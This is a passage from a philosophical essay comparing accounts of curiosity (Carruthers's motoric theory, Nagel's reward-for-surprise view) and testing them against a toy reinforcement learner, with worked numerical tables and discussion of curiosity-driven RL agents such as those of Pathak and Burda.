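The simple learner doesn't have procedural metacognition as Proust describes it. It goes through doors but has no informational goal, and it does nothing like searching its memory or trying to identify a room. It corrects its table using errors about reward that comes from outside the table, which is ordinary reinforcement and not the internal kind. It never compares how confident it was with how well it did. It also doesn't predict how much it would learn behind either door, so it lacks the second step that Goupil and Proust require. Someone who takes conscious feelings to be essential could rule it out on that ground alone, since there is no reason to think that it feels anything.

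The learner is more likely to count as curious on Carruthers's account, which requires much less. The learner has no accumulators and never tries to recognise anything, but it keeps a visit count for each room, and a low count might be its version of *not known*.

The count does carry some information about what the learner has yet to learn. Each value in the table starts at an arbitrary 0, which experience gradually replaces. With a learning rate of 0.5, each visit halves the weight of the starting value, and the remaining weight can be compared with the bonus.

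| Visits to room B | Weight of the starting value in door B's value | Bonus on that visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.32 |
| 100 | close to 0% | 0.10 |

When door B's count is 1, half the weight in its value still comes from a number the programmer made up. This is a fact about the learner's own state, and clearly a kind of ignorance. Programmers include counts because bonuses based on them help a program explore efficiently, which a counter that produced random numbers would not do. So the count carries information about the learner's ignorance, and that information helps explain why the counter is in the program. This looks like Carruthers's argument about the cat.

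The match is poor, though. By the tenth visit, experience has replaced the starting value almost completely, but the bonus is still nearly a third of its original size. If the room had a second door, the learner could enter fifty times through that door and have a count of fifty while knowing nothing about the value of the first door. These mismatches may mean that the count represents visits quite accurately and doesn't represent ignorance at all. They don't prove it, because a signal can represent something inaccurately, as a faulty fuel gauge does.

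One way to decide is to imagine changing what the learner knows without changing its visit counts. If someone resets every value in the table to 0 but leaves the counts alone, the learner loses everything it had learned, but its bonuses stay small. If someone resets the counts and leaves the table alone, the bonuses become large again although the learner has forgotten nothing. By contrast, if a cat lost its memory of mice, the next mouse would no longer activate the MOUSE accumulator, and NOT KNOWN would probably win. Unlike the learner's bonuses, which depend only on a separate tally of visits, the cat's signal depends on what is in its memory.

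The count's role in the learner can be fully explained by saying that it records visits. Someone could argue that it also represents ignorance, because the programmers put it there to stand in for uncertainty. But that would make its content depend on their intentions, whereas Carruthers's argument about the cat depends on what the signal does for the cat.

The other difficulty is that the learner's count only trains its values. A low count can affect later choices, but it doesn't make the learner do anything about its ignorance at the time, whereas the cat's signal makes it investigate whatever it has failed to recognise. The program by Rashid and colleagues that checks a count before it chooses an action comes closer to the cat in this respect.

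Training is relevant to curiosity on Carruthers's account, because his second signal also works by rewarding the animal. The novelty bonus resembles that signal more than it resembles *not known*. The learner receives the bonus while it is in an unfamiliar room, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led there. But it would receive the bonus even if it had learned nothing in the room.

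## Curiosity as an urge to investigate, without questions

In Carruthers's earlier account, when the cat fails to recognise the mechanical toy, the ignorance signal leads to a question, which moves the cat to investigate. But if the signal alone could make the cat approach and sniff, the question would be unnecessary. Carruthers now thinks the question is unnecessary. He is the sole author of *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, which *Mind & Language* published online on 23 February 2026, according to MetaTOC's listing for the journal. The paper's objections to the questioning account therefore come from one of that account's main defenders.

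"Motoric" means having to do with movement. On the new theory, curiosity is an urge to look, approach, sniff or handle, together with the animal's attraction to these actions. Carruthers thinks Kidd and Hayden may have had an early version of this idea when they suggested that curiosity is a drive for information.

### From ignorance to movement

The theory treats curiosity as one emotion among others. Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, explains that the appraisal that begins an emotion makes an event seem good or bad, arouses the body, and produces an urge to move, such as to retreat in fear or to approach in curiosity. The creature acts on this urge unless something inhibits it.

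In curiosity, the ignorance signal serves as the appraisal. It activates tendencies to pay attention, come closer, and do whatever else suits the species and the situation, before the animal has decided anything. These tendencies can be very abstract. In a 2010 experiment by Krieglmeyer and colleagues, people pressed keys to move a figure up or down a screen, depending on whether a word was a noun or an adjective. They were faster to move it towards pleasant words and away from unpleasant ones, whether that meant moving it up or down, although the words' pleasantness was irrelevant to the task. They seem to have had an automatic impulse to get closer to good things, using whichever key would do it. Because the experiment tested responses to pleasant and unpleasant words, it supports the general claim about emotions but doesn't show that ignorance produces the same impulse.

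When the brain prepares a movement, it also predicts how the movement will look and feel. Even dragonflies seem to use these predictions, which are called forward models. The brain then evaluates the predicted movement, and movements that take more effort seem worse.

Carruthers also supposes that the brain evaluates investigative movements for the reward they are likely to bring. Sniffing at a strange object might seem slightly good to an animal from birth, and experience would then make it seem better or worse. He presents this as consistent with research on how people imagine the future. Without this supposition, the theory would include an urge to investigate but wouldn't explain how the animal compares investigating with other things it could do.

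As in Carruthers's earlier account, learning is rewarding, so an animal can acquire ways of investigating that it was not born with. The reward is greater when the animal learns a lot or learns something relevant to its concerns. This would explain how the macaques in Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's experiment came to prefer a target of a particular colour. Looking at that colour isn't an inborn way to find out about water, but it had repeatedly ended the monkeys' uncertainty. As an animal learns, its ignorance signal weakens, and investigating becomes less urgent and less attractive.

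### A rat pup in a new maze

Suppose a rat pup reaches the entrance to an unfamiliar corridor. It doesn't recognise the place, so the ignorance signal becomes active, and the pup feels an urge to go forward and sniff. Its brain predicts what going forward will be like, and the prediction seems attractive. The pup runs down the corridor and learns something about the layout, which is rewarding. On its next trip it recognises more, so the signal is weaker.

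Some made-up numbers show how the urge could fade and when the pup would stop. The corridor's unfamiliarity starts at 1 and halves with each trip. The value of a trip is the reward the pup expects from exploring, which is ten times the unfamiliarity, minus 2 for effort. The pup could instead return to its nest, which is worth 2.

| Trip | Unfamiliarity | Expected reward | Value after effort | What the pup does |
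|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 8.0 | Explores |
| 2 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 3.0 | Explores |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Goes to the nest |

A cold pup, for whom the nest was worth 5, would go back after one trip even though it was just as curious about the corridor. The pup's curiosity varies in degree because the signal does, and the pup doesn't need to represent how much of the maze it has learned or how much would be enough.

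The pup also has to explore corridors that it can't yet see, and Nagel objected that an ignorance signal comes too late to explain this. Carruthers could use forward models to reply. In a familiar corridor, the pup can predict what it will see a few steps further on, but it can't do this for what lies round a new corner. If failing to form an expectation were enough to produce the signal, the pup could feel an urge to turn the corner before it had met anything strange.

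### Weighing curiosity against fear

The questioning account left it unclear how someone could weigh her curiosity about what a bear will do against her fear of it. The motoric theory attaches a value to the action of watching. Suppose watching the bear is worth 3 to her, an attack would be worth −100, and leaving is worth 0. If the chance of an attack is 1%, staying is worth 3 − 1 = 2, and she stays. If the chance is 5%, staying is worth 3 − 5 = −2, and she leaves, even though she is just as curious.

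Carruthers argues in *Pleasure and Desire* that an action's attractiveness affects decisions directly, while the urge to act affects them only indirectly, because resisting it takes effort and is therefore unpleasant. This helps explain why people look at bad car accidents even when they know the sight will upset them. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* suggests that terrible events produce an especially strong ignorance signal, and that the resulting urge may be too quick to stop. Even if a passing driver has time to resist, resisting is unpleasant, like not scratching an itch. She may also expect to learn a lot by looking. Either consideration could outweigh the distress she expects.

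If watching the bear seems good because it will lead to learning, the person might seem to be thinking about her own knowledge after all, which Carruthers was trying not to assume. Carruthers replies that an urge to direct attention somewhere can have a positive value without the creature representing attention as such. The same reply works for learning, because an action that has often been rewarding can seem attractive even if nothing in the creature represents the reason for the reward.

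This is a good reply, but defenders of the questioning account can use it too. They could say that a question starts the search but the brain assigns value to looking, and Carruthers thinks they should accept that the brain evaluates investigative movements in this way. They can then explain how curiosity is weighed against fear as easily as he can. His theory still has fewer parts, so the choice between the accounts depends on whether the question explains anything.

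### Is the question a "mere gloss"?

A critic might say that an animal exploring in widening circles is implicitly asking what is around it, and that one sniffing at an object is asking what the object is. Carruthers accepts that people can talk this way, but he calls the implicit question about the pup's surroundings "a mere gloss on what really does the explanatory work".

Carruthers has no objection to implicit mental states in general. Human vision relies on the assumption that light comes from above, which can be built into a rule for interpreting images without any symbol that stands for it. Similarly, someone might go straight from thinking that John sees what is in a box to thinking that John knows what is in it, because her mind follows a rule that embodies the principle that seeing leads to knowing. In these cases, the implicit information explains why the mind draws one conclusion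 and not another. For the rat pup, however, he thinks that the attraction of exploring, the reward from learning and the fading urge already explain everything.

One way to test whether curiosity is just an urge to investigate is to compare two animals with the same urge but different questions. Suppose two monkeys both feel an urge to look into tube A. One has seen someone hide a grape in either tube A or tube B, and the other has heard an odd noise from tube A. If both look in and find a beetle but no grape, the first learns that the grape is in B, and the second learns what made the noise. If they could see a grape but not the beetle, only the first would have its answer. Their shared urge to look can't explain why different discoveries satisfy them.

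Carruthers can explain the difference by what caused the urge. In the first monkey, the ignorance signal came from competition between *grape in A* and *grape in B*, so only information that settled the competition would stop it. In the second monkey, the signal came from a failure to recognise a sound. This explanation works, but it relies on a set of possibilities that the first monkey's brain has left open. Many philosophers think a question simply is a set of possible answers, so on their view the first monkey would have most of what a question requires.

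Carruthers could reply that these possibilities help cause the monkey's curiosity without being part of its content. This difference between the theories is real but smaller than the phrase "mere gloss" suggests. His claim is more convincing for the rat pup, which may have no particular possibilities in mind as it runs down a corridor.

### Children's questions and the origins of the universe

If curiosity contains no questions, it isn't obvious how children learn to ask them. On the questioning account, a toddler who says "Where ball?" is putting into words a question she already has in mind. On the motoric theory, asking is another investigative action, like peering or sniffing, and she learns it because it leads to rewarding discoveries.

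*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* suggests two ways this could happen. When the hero of a story has to choose what to do, a parent reading it to a child may say, "What will little-bear do? Let's turn the page and find out." The next page satisfies the child's curiosity, so she learns that "what will" tends to come before a reward. She could also learn by watching others. She might hear one parent ask the other on a call, "When will you be home?", and see that the answer was useful because it let the parent start dinner. To learn this way, she would already need to understand some language and have some idea of what other people want.

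Reward could teach a child that asking is worthwhile, but it is harder to see how it could teach her which question to ask. A four-year-old can ask why fish don't drown even though nobody has rewarded her for those words. Something must connect her ignorance about fish with that particular sentence. On the questioning account, the content of her curiosity does. Carruthers would have to say that her thoughts about fish and breathing cause both the ignorance signal and the choice of words, which would again give those thoughts much of the role that the questioning account gives to a question.

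Adults are also curious about things they can't approach or handle, such as the origins of the universe. Carruthers's explanation is that learning a little about a topic is rewarding, which makes learning more about it attractive, until little is left to learn. This is a plausible account of why people's interests differ. A child whose family talks about the stars may become curious about cosmology, while her neighbour becomes curious about football.

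Carruthers finds it harder to explain curiosity that arises suddenly, as when someone lying in the bath wonders what there was before the Big Bang. He draws on his theory of mind-wandering, an activity he treats in *Mental actions* as more like an action than philosophers usually suppose. In his theory, a brain network evaluates thoughts and memories that have become active unconsciously, and the most relevant ones become conscious. Some of these might be predictions that have lost out to an ignorance signal, accompanied by abstract representations of ways to investigate. The person would then become curious about something new.

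The theory seems weakest here, because the movements no longer help much in identifying what someone is curious about. The woman in the bath may have the same urge to reach for her phone whether she is wondering about the Big Bang or the depth of the Pacific. She can also be curious about something that no action would reveal, such as what Cleopatra's voice sounded like. A defender of the theory can appeal to mental actions such as imagining, and the theory allows concepts in the appraisal that starts the curiosity. But then her thoughts determine what she is curious about, and the urge only moves her to do something about it.

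People may be wrong when they say "I wanted to know", if Carruthers's account of action is right. In *Illusions of Intentionality*, he describes a hiker who runs from a bear and later explains that he wanted to get away. Carruthers thinks this explanation is false, because an automatic urge made the hiker run before he had any such goal. Similarly, a driver who glances at an accident may say that she wanted to know what had happened when she had only an urge to look. This weakens the evidence that Haziza draws from how people talk, at least for quick reactions. It applies much less to a scholar who spends months planning a trip to see a manuscript and says that she wanted to know what was in it.

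### Bees, ants and fixed routines

Every part of the motoric theory can work without concepts, so Carruthers sees no objection in principle to applying it to insects. Nagel (2023) notes in *Knowledge and surprise* that some researchers attribute curiosity even to fruit flies. A critic might reject the theory because it applies so widely, arguing that many simple creatures have routines that gather information, and that if all of these count as curiosity, we learn little by calling a creature curious.

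The first flights of bees are a good test. *The Ontogeny of Bumblebee Flight Trajectories* describes how a bumblebee leaving her nest for the first time backs away from it in zigzags or widening arcs. She learns where home is during these flights. Bertrand and Sonntag (2023), in *The potential underlying mechanisms during learning flights*, report that a bee caught after her first flight flies straight home if released inside the area she has visited, but searches for a long time if released outside it.

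Bees also explore more when they know less. According to *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight*, honeybees need four to six flights to learn the area within about 500 metres of the hive, but bees that have already learned to judge distance and use the sun as a compass need only one or two to learn the hive's new location after it moves. Degen, Hovestadt and colleagues (2018) tracked these later flights by radar in *Exploratory behavior of re-orienting foragers differs from other flight patterns of honeybees*. According to *Spatial Vision and Visually Guided Behavior in Apidae*, an experienced bee whose hive has not moved flies straight out, and repeats the learning flight only if something has disturbed the nearby landmarks.

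All this fits a graded urge that weakens with learning, but a fixed routine could produce much of it. The arcs might simply be a response to an unfamiliar view. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* distinguishes the stereotyped turning and looking at the hive entrance from the longer flights, which go in different directions and cover increasing distances. The turning and looking seems more like a fixed routine, and the longer flights more like exploration.

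The motoric theory requires more for curiosity than a routine that ignorance triggers and learning ends. Investigating must also seem attractive, in a way that the animal can weigh against other things, and learning must be rewarding. Experiments could test whether a bee will give up some sugar to complete a learning flight, or whether she will repeat an arbitrary new movement because it has led her to learn something. Bees weigh sugar against heat, so they might also weigh it against a chance to learn.

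A lost ant's search is a clearer case of a routine that might not count as curiosity. Insects carried to a new place often search in loops and arcs. Bertrand and Sonntag describe how an ant that can't keep track of its distance and direction from home searches until it crosses its usual route, then follows the route back. The search lasts as long as the ant doesn't know where it is. But the ant is looking for its nest, and it could keep searching until it meets a familiar view. If so, it needs neither an attraction to searching nor a reward from learning, and the theory gives no reason to call it curious.

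Carruthers's conditions are therefore harder to meet than they first seem, and it is hard to tell by observing an insect whether it meets them. Without better data on how insects explore, he can claim only that bees *could* be curious. Some critics will still think that an insect that met all his conditions would lack something, because it wouldn't be wondering about anything. They would make the same objection about the rat pup.

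### The simple learner's pull towards door B

On this account, the simple learner can't be ruled out as curious just because it has no questions. It also has something like an attraction to actions that have been rewarding. After one visit to room B, the learner is drawn to door B, and it can weigh this attraction against food.

The attraction doesn't have to be conscious. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers allows for unconscious pleasure, such as the reward signals that some brain structures receive from the gut when we eat sugar or fat. But he thinks that pleasure represents adaptive value, and the learner's rewards are whatever its programmer chose. Someone who followed him closely could therefore deny that the numbers in the table make anything seem good to the learner.

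Several parts of the theory apply only to animals and are not requirements for curiosity in general. A curious creature does not have to sniff or have inborn ways of investigating, because the theory allows for learned ones. Carruthers also leaves bodily arousal out of his explanation of curiosity, so the learner's lack of it does not count against its being curious.

It is less clear whether the theory requires forward models. The learner has none, so its values attach to actions, not to predictions of their results. Carruthers includes the likely consequences of investigative movements in the content of curiosity when he sums up his theory, which suggests that prediction is essential. But the abstract of *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* mentions only that investigation seems attractive and that learning is rewarding, and elsewhere in the paper the value can attach to the urge itself. The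 more natural reading is that a curious creature must represent investigative actions as attractive, and that animals use forward models to do this. If so, the learner could be curious without them.

The learner's delayed response to its ignorance is a more serious problem. Carruthers writes only that his theory "might best" include a separate ignorance signal, so he may not think every curious creature needs one. But ignorance must somehow produce the urge while the creature is still ignorant. Door B has no pull on the learner before the first visit, and afterwards its pull lags behind the visit count. High starting values would largely solve this.

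They wouldn't solve the problem with the reward. The theory requires learning to be rewarding, and Carruthers says this reward results from a reduction in the ignorance signal. Suppose we treat the novelty bonus, 1/√N, as a measure of the learner's ignorance about room B. The table compares the bonus the learner gets on each visit with how much the visit reduces that measure.

| Visit to room B | Bonus received | Reduction in the measure since the last visit |
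|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |

By the hundredth visit, the bonus is about two hundred times as large as the reduction. *Breaking down (and moving beyond) novelty as a trigger of curiosity* (2024) argues that, in people, signs of a chance to learn something useful have stronger empirical support than novelty as triggers of curiosity. On the motoric theory, then, the simple learner isn't curious even with high starting values, because it gets its reward for entering a seldom-visited room and would get the same reward if it learned nothing there.

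## Reward for surprise as a desire for knowledge

Nagel describes a reward for surprise, which follows learning more closely than a novelty bonus does. She argues that a creature that finds surprise rewarding desires knowledge for its own sake, even if it can't reflect on what knowledge is. Haziza defends a similar conclusion mainly from how people describe curiosity, whereas Nagel starts from how animals and artificial agents learn.

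### Knowledge in an agent that cannot reflect

Nagel takes knowledge to be a *factive* mental state, meaning that a creature can be in it only if the state's content is true. Someone can believe that it is raining when it isn't, but she can't know that it is. This definition doesn't require the creature to have a concept of knowledge.

Nagel's example of an unreflective agent with knowledge is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It started with random estimates of how good each move was, and received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A lucky win might make it overrate a bad move for a while, but millions of varied games would correct that estimate. Suppose the trained program ranks one move highest, and that move is in fact best in every position the program treats as similar. In Nagel's view, the program then knows which move to make, since its ranking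 is stable only because it is true.

AlphaZero acquired this knowledge without curiosity, since it was rewarded only for winning. Nagel thinks curiosity becomes important when rewards are rare. By one estimate, random play in *Montezuma's Revenge* reaches the first reward about once in 500,000 attempts. An average person scores about 4,700 points, but AlphaZero's successor MuZero scored nothing after a million rounds of training, in results from 2020. Bellemare and colleagues' program had already done much better in 2016 with its novelty bonus.

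Animals also find food and mates only occasionally, and what they learn by exploring may become useful much later. Nagel cites a 1988 experiment by Renner in which a noisy remote-controlled car chased rats around an arena with a hidden escape route. All the rats explored the arena, but only those raised with toys and tunnels escaped within three minutes. This shows that early experience with objects can help rats escape, though growing up in a bare cage may harm them in other ways.

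### The argument from surprise

Nagel's argument has five steps:

1. Animals learn mainly by correcting predictions that turn out to be wrong.
2. A surprising event is therefore an occasion for gaining knowledge.
3. Surprise can itself be rewarding, and an animal that finds it so will learn to do things that lead to surprise.
4. The function of this reward is to make the animal gain knowledge faster.
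5. The animal's curiosity is therefore a desire for knowledge.

The first step draws on a standard theory of conditioning, which Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972. On this theory, a dog that hears a tone before each meal learns quickly at first, because the food is unexpected. Once the tone leads the dog to expect exactly the food it gets, further meals teach it nothing about the tone. For the third step, Nagel cites evidence that animals release dopamine after surprising experiences of all kinds, not only surprising rewards.

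The reward doesn't have to come every time. A predator keeps stalking although most hunts fail, and a person keeps checking a mailbox that is usually empty. So an animal can acquire a habit of investigating even if it rarely finds anything unexpected.

The fourth step relies on the comparison with thirst. In her lecture *Knowledge and surprise*, Nagel calls curiosity "a thirst for knowledge gain". In thirst, ion concentration in the forebrain is only a signal of how hydrated the body is. Similarly, Nagel thinks the brain detects surprise, which is usually a sign that the animal's knowledge is changing. This signal is imperfect, since an illusion may be surprising and produce a false belief, but it can still be useful.

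### White noise on a television

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, imagined an agent watching a television that shows white noise. Every frame is a new random pattern of dots, so the screen shows a huge amount of information in the technical sense, but the noise contains no regularity for the agent to discover. A dark room is boring for a different reason, because the agent immediately learns all there is to know about it.

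Nagel uses this example to explain why she prefers surprise to visit counts. Each frame is a state the agent has never visited, so a count-based reward would keep it watching. But she thinks the noise is unsurprising, because the agent has no particular expectations about the dots. She also thinks counting works best in small worlds where actions have fixed results.

However, researchers often measure surprise by how improbable an event was, and by that measure the noise is extremely surprising. Suppose the screen has 1,000 dots, each black or white with equal probability. Every frame then has a surprise of 1,000 bits, even for an agent that knows exactly how the noise works. An agent rewarded for this kind of surprise would keep watching the television, because the reward would never decline.

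Nagel means surprise in the more ordinary sense of a violated expectation. One way to measure that would be to subtract the surprise the agent expected from the surprise it got. The noise would then bring no reward, because the agent expects 1,000 bits and gets 1,000. But this measure can also miss opportunities to learn. Suppose an agent has no idea whether a new lever will turn on a light, so it gives each result a probability of one half. Either result then brings the 1 bit the agent expected, so the first pull brings no reward, even though the agent has almost everything to learn about the lever.

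This fits Nagel's point that partly familiar things create the best prospects for surprise, because the agent has expectations about them that can turn out to be wrong. It fits less well with the octopuses she describes, which approach every object dropped into their tank within minutes. They may have general expectations about objects, but they seem to be attracted to each one before they could have formed expectations about it in particular.

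### Predicting only what matters

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) built the agents that Nagel discusses in most detail. They wanted to reward an agent for failing to predict the results of its actions, but not for failing to predict irrelevant details. An agent that tried to predict every pixel could get stuck watching leaves move in a breeze, because it would keep mispredicting their movement. They point out that agents that use visit counts have the same problem.

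Their solution was to have the agent learn which features of the image to predict. One network received the images before and after an action and had to work out which action the agent had taken. The leaves don't help with this, so the network had no reason to record them. A second network, the forward model, then used the features and the action to predict the features of the next image. The agent's reward was proportional to the squared difference between the predicted and actual features:

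reward = (η / 2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

Here η sets the size of the reward. If η is 1 and the forward model predicts features of (1, 0) when the actual features are (1, 2), the reward is half of 2², which is 2. As the forward model improves, familiar actions bring less reward.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms, where the only outside reward came from finding a vest. When white noise covered 40% of the agent's view, the agent with learned features scored perfectly. An agent that predicted pixels did badly, although it had succeeded without the noise. When the agents started farthest from the vest, the one with learned features found it in 66% of runs and the pixel-predicting one never did.

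They also trained an agent to play *Super Mario Bros.* with prediction error as its only reward. It learned to get through more than 30% of the first level and to dodge or kill enemies. Dying limited how much of the game it saw, so staying alive brought it more reward. It got stuck at a pit that it could cross only by pressing a precise sequence of keys.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) extended the method to 54 environments, mostly Atari games, again without using game scores as rewards. Agents with learned features scored better than random play in 75% of the Atari games. Agents with features from a random, untrained network did so in 70%, so much of the success didn't depend on learning what the agent could affect. But the learned features seemed to work better on new levels of *Super Mario Bros.* A later paper, *Learning To Explore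 With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), still describes features learned by working out the agent's actions as the best option for this kind of reward.

### A television with a remote control

The learned features help an agent ignore noise unrelated to its actions. But if the agent can change the channel on a TV, the picture is evidence of what the agent just did, so the features may include it. If each button press brings up a random channel, the agent can't learn to predict the next one, so it can keep rewarding itself by pressing the button.

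Burda and colleagues put such a television in a maze where the agent also had an outside reward to find. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. This happens because the agent is rewarded for surprise, and random events surprise even an agent that knows their probabilities perfectly. On average, its surprise equals the entropy of the events, so a fair coin gives it 1 bit of surprise per flip, however many flips it has seen.

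Nagel recognises this trap and suggests that animals may avoid it because reinforcement learning favours long-term reward. They would pass up the small surprise of a coin flip for actions that could lead to more surprise later. She contrasts the coin with the trick pens, where a click can also reveal whether that pen gives shocks and so create an expectation that might later prove false.

Looking further ahead only delays the coin flipping. Suppose a maze offers surprises of 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits on successive steps and then nothing, and each reward loses 10% of its value per step of delay. The discounted total is about 9 bits for the maze and 10 bits for endless flips of a fair coin. The agent does best by exploring the maze first and then flipping the coin forever. Nagel's other suggestions are more convincing. Animals seldom have an easy way to produce random events, and people do sometimes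 get stuck flipping through channels.

The agents that Gruaz and colleagues simulated in 2025 behaved much as this calculation predicts. Some environments contained a room where actions had partly random results. Surprise-seeking agents explored well at first, but once they learned enough about the environment, they spent much of their time in that room. For agents that sought information gain, the reward fell towards zero everywhere, and they ended up moving at random.

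The table shows the results of applying the two formulas from that study to an agent with two buttons. One button always turns a lamp on, while the other leaves it on or off at random. The agent starts by treating on and off as equally likely. Rewards are in bits, and those for the random button are averages.

| Press | Surprise, reliable button | Surprise, random button | Information gain, reliable button | Information gain, random button |
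|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.21 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 1.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Surprise indicates learning well for the reliable button but poorly for the random one. Gruaz and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale. While an agent was learning about a mixed environment by moving at random, its surprise and information gain correlated at 0.87 or higher. Once it knew all the probabilities, random events still surprised it, but its information gain was always zero. This supports Nagel's claim that surprise usually marks a change in knowledge, but only while the agent still has a lot to learn.

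Even information gain can occur without a gain in knowledge. The agent's first estimate for the random button is correct, at 50%, but the first press raises its estimate for whichever result occurred to 75%. The agent receives a reward of 0.21 bits for becoming less accurate. Nagel can accept this, because she expects any signal in the brain to be an imperfect sign of knowledge.

The best reward in these simulations combined novelty and information gain. Agents that sought both came close to the best performance on every measure, across 135 kinds of environment. But each environment had only about a hundred states, and the agents had perfect memories. Measuring how much an agent has learned is much harder with images. Nagel mentions the crude method of rewarding a fall in prediction error, and a known problem with it. A robot could earn a large reward by looking away from a fluttering leaf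 towards a blank wall, because its errors would fall although it had learned nothing.

### From a function to a desire

Even if surprise became rewarding because it leads to knowledge, a curious animal need not want knowledge, just as a hungry animal need not want nutrients. Sexual desire evolved because it leads to offspring, but people who use contraception want sex while trying not to have children.

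Nagel could reply that surprise is only a signal. A thirsty animal doesn't want a particular ion concentration in its forebrain, so there is no reason to think that a curious animal wants surprise. This is a good reply to the view that curiosity is just a desire for surprise. But the thirsty animal wants to drink, and drinking is neither the signal nor the function of thirst. The closest equivalent in curiosity is wanting to investigate, which is how Carruthers's motoric theory describes curiosity. The comparison with thirst therefore fits his theory at least as well as hers.

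We can also look at what a creature chooses when one option offers more surprise and another offers the knowledge it wants. Suppose someone reading a detective novel is 90% sure that the butler did it. The last page offers her an average surprise of only 0.47 bits, less than half of the one bit she would get from flipping a fair coin. Most people would still rather read the page, and would be satisfied to learn that it was the butler. This suggests that people want to know the answer, and that surprise isn't the only reward in human curiosity.

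An agent whose only reward is surprise would choose the coin. If it kept flipping after it had learned everything about the coin, a desire for surprise would predict its behaviour better than a desire for knowledge. Nagel suggests that self-consciousness may help people avoid wasting their curiosity on chance events. If so, the case for a desire for knowledge is clearest in creatures that can think about what they know. But she wanted to show that animals can have this desire without such thoughts. She could instead propose that animals have a better signal than surprise, such as one that responds to learning, which wouldn't require them to reflect.

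Machines raise a further difficulty about function. Natural selection can explain why surprise is rewarding to a rat, but a program's reward has a function only because a programmer put it there for a purpose. One programmer might reward surprise to make the program learn about its world, and another to get a higher game score. If function determines what an agent wants, two identical programs could want different things. Nagel attributes mental states to such programs, but she allows readers to treat them only as models, and those readers needn't decide whether a program wants anything.

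The first four steps of the argument are plausible for many animals, apart from the problem of random events. The fifth step also requires that a desire be for whatever its reward has the function of producing. This claim would allow a rat to desire knowledge without having a concept of knowledge, but someone who rejects it can accept all of Nagel's evidence and say that the rat only wants to investigate.

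### The simple learner with a reward for surprise

The simple learner can gain some knowledge in Nagel's sense. If one door always has more food behind it, the learner will assign that door a higher value once the novelty bonuses have faded, and this ranking will be stable because it is true. But Nagel calls AlphaZero incurious even though it has far more knowledge of this kind.

On the most natural reading of Nagel's account, the simple learner isn't curious. Surprise, in her account, is a sign that a learner's knowledge has changed. The novelty bonus isn't such a sign, because it rewards visits, and the learner has no expectations about the rooms for a visit to correct. The bonus does send the learner to places where it may find out about food, and a programmer could have added it for that purpose, but on this reading that doesn't make it a desire for knowledge.

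Suppose we remove the bonus and add a small predictor that estimates which of two rooms is behind each door. After each visit, the learner's reward is how surprising the room was given the predictor's estimate, and the predictor corrects that estimate. The learner still chooses doors using its table of values, and the predictor affects only the reward. Pathak and colleagues divided their agent in much the same way, with one part producing the reward and another choosing actions.

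This change makes the learner lose interest much sooner. Suppose door B always leads to the same room, and a familiar third door always brings food worth 0.1 and nothing else. We use the prediction rule from the lamp example and keep the learning rate at 0.5. After the first visit, door B is worth 0.50 with either reward. Its value falls below the third door's 0.1 after nine visits with the reward for surprise, and after about a hundred with the novelty bonus.

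Nagel's account gives a good reason to call the new learner curious, or at least to treat it as a model of a curious creature. Its reward depends on how well its own predictions fit the world, and the errors that produce the reward also improve those predictions. Erasing the predictor's memory would make the familiar room surprising again, whereas erasing the simple learner's values would leave its bonus unchanged.

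Neither learner represents its own ignorance as such. The predictor's estimates are about rooms, and nothing in it represents the learner or what the learner knows. The verdicts on the two learners can still differ because Nagel looks for a reward whose function is to produce knowledge, not a thought about knowledge. Someone who requires such a thought will say that neither learner is curious.

Even with the reward for surprise, door B still starts with a value of 0, so the new learner will first go through it only by chance. Nagel says that an action can seem good because similar actions have led to surprise before, but the table stores a separate value for each door, so surprises behind one door can't make another more attractive.

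Rewarding surprise also creates a new problem. If door B led to either of the two rooms at random, every visit would yield about 1 bit of surprise, and the learner would go on choosing that door over food worth 0.1 indefinitely. This learner has the better claim to be curious on Nagel's account, but it would get stuck in this small world, whereas the simple learner would leave for the food after enough visits to both rooms.

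## What would have to be added to the simple learner

Even when the simple learner was rewarded for surprise, it first went through door B only by chance. A programmer could fix this and then add other parts, each bringing the learner closer to meeting one or more of the accounts of curiosity, but some doubts would remain whatever the programmer added.

### Letting the count affect the choice

Suppose the simple learner also keeps a count for each door and consults it before choosing, as the program by Rashid and colleagues does. The bonus that their program adds to each action's value has the general form

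C / (N + 1)^M

Here N is the number of times the agent has taken the action, C sets the size of the bonus, and M sets how fast it shrinks. With C at 1 and M at 1/2, the bonus has nearly the same shape as the novelty bonus. In the two-door example, where the learner has used door A 99 times and door B never, door A now scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and door B scores 0 + 1 = 1.00, so the learner goes through door B on the next trial.

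The table covers door B from that point on. The last column shows the door's score if the programmer also removes the old novelty reward, which keeps the value of an empty room at 0.

| Visits to B so far | Value of B | Bonus when choosing | Score of B | Score without the novelty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.18 | 0.58 |
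| 3 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1.09 | 0.50 |

If the learner still receives the novelty reward, door B's score rises after the first visit, because the learner counts novelty twice. Without that reward, door B is most attractive before the first visit and becomes less attractive with each visit.

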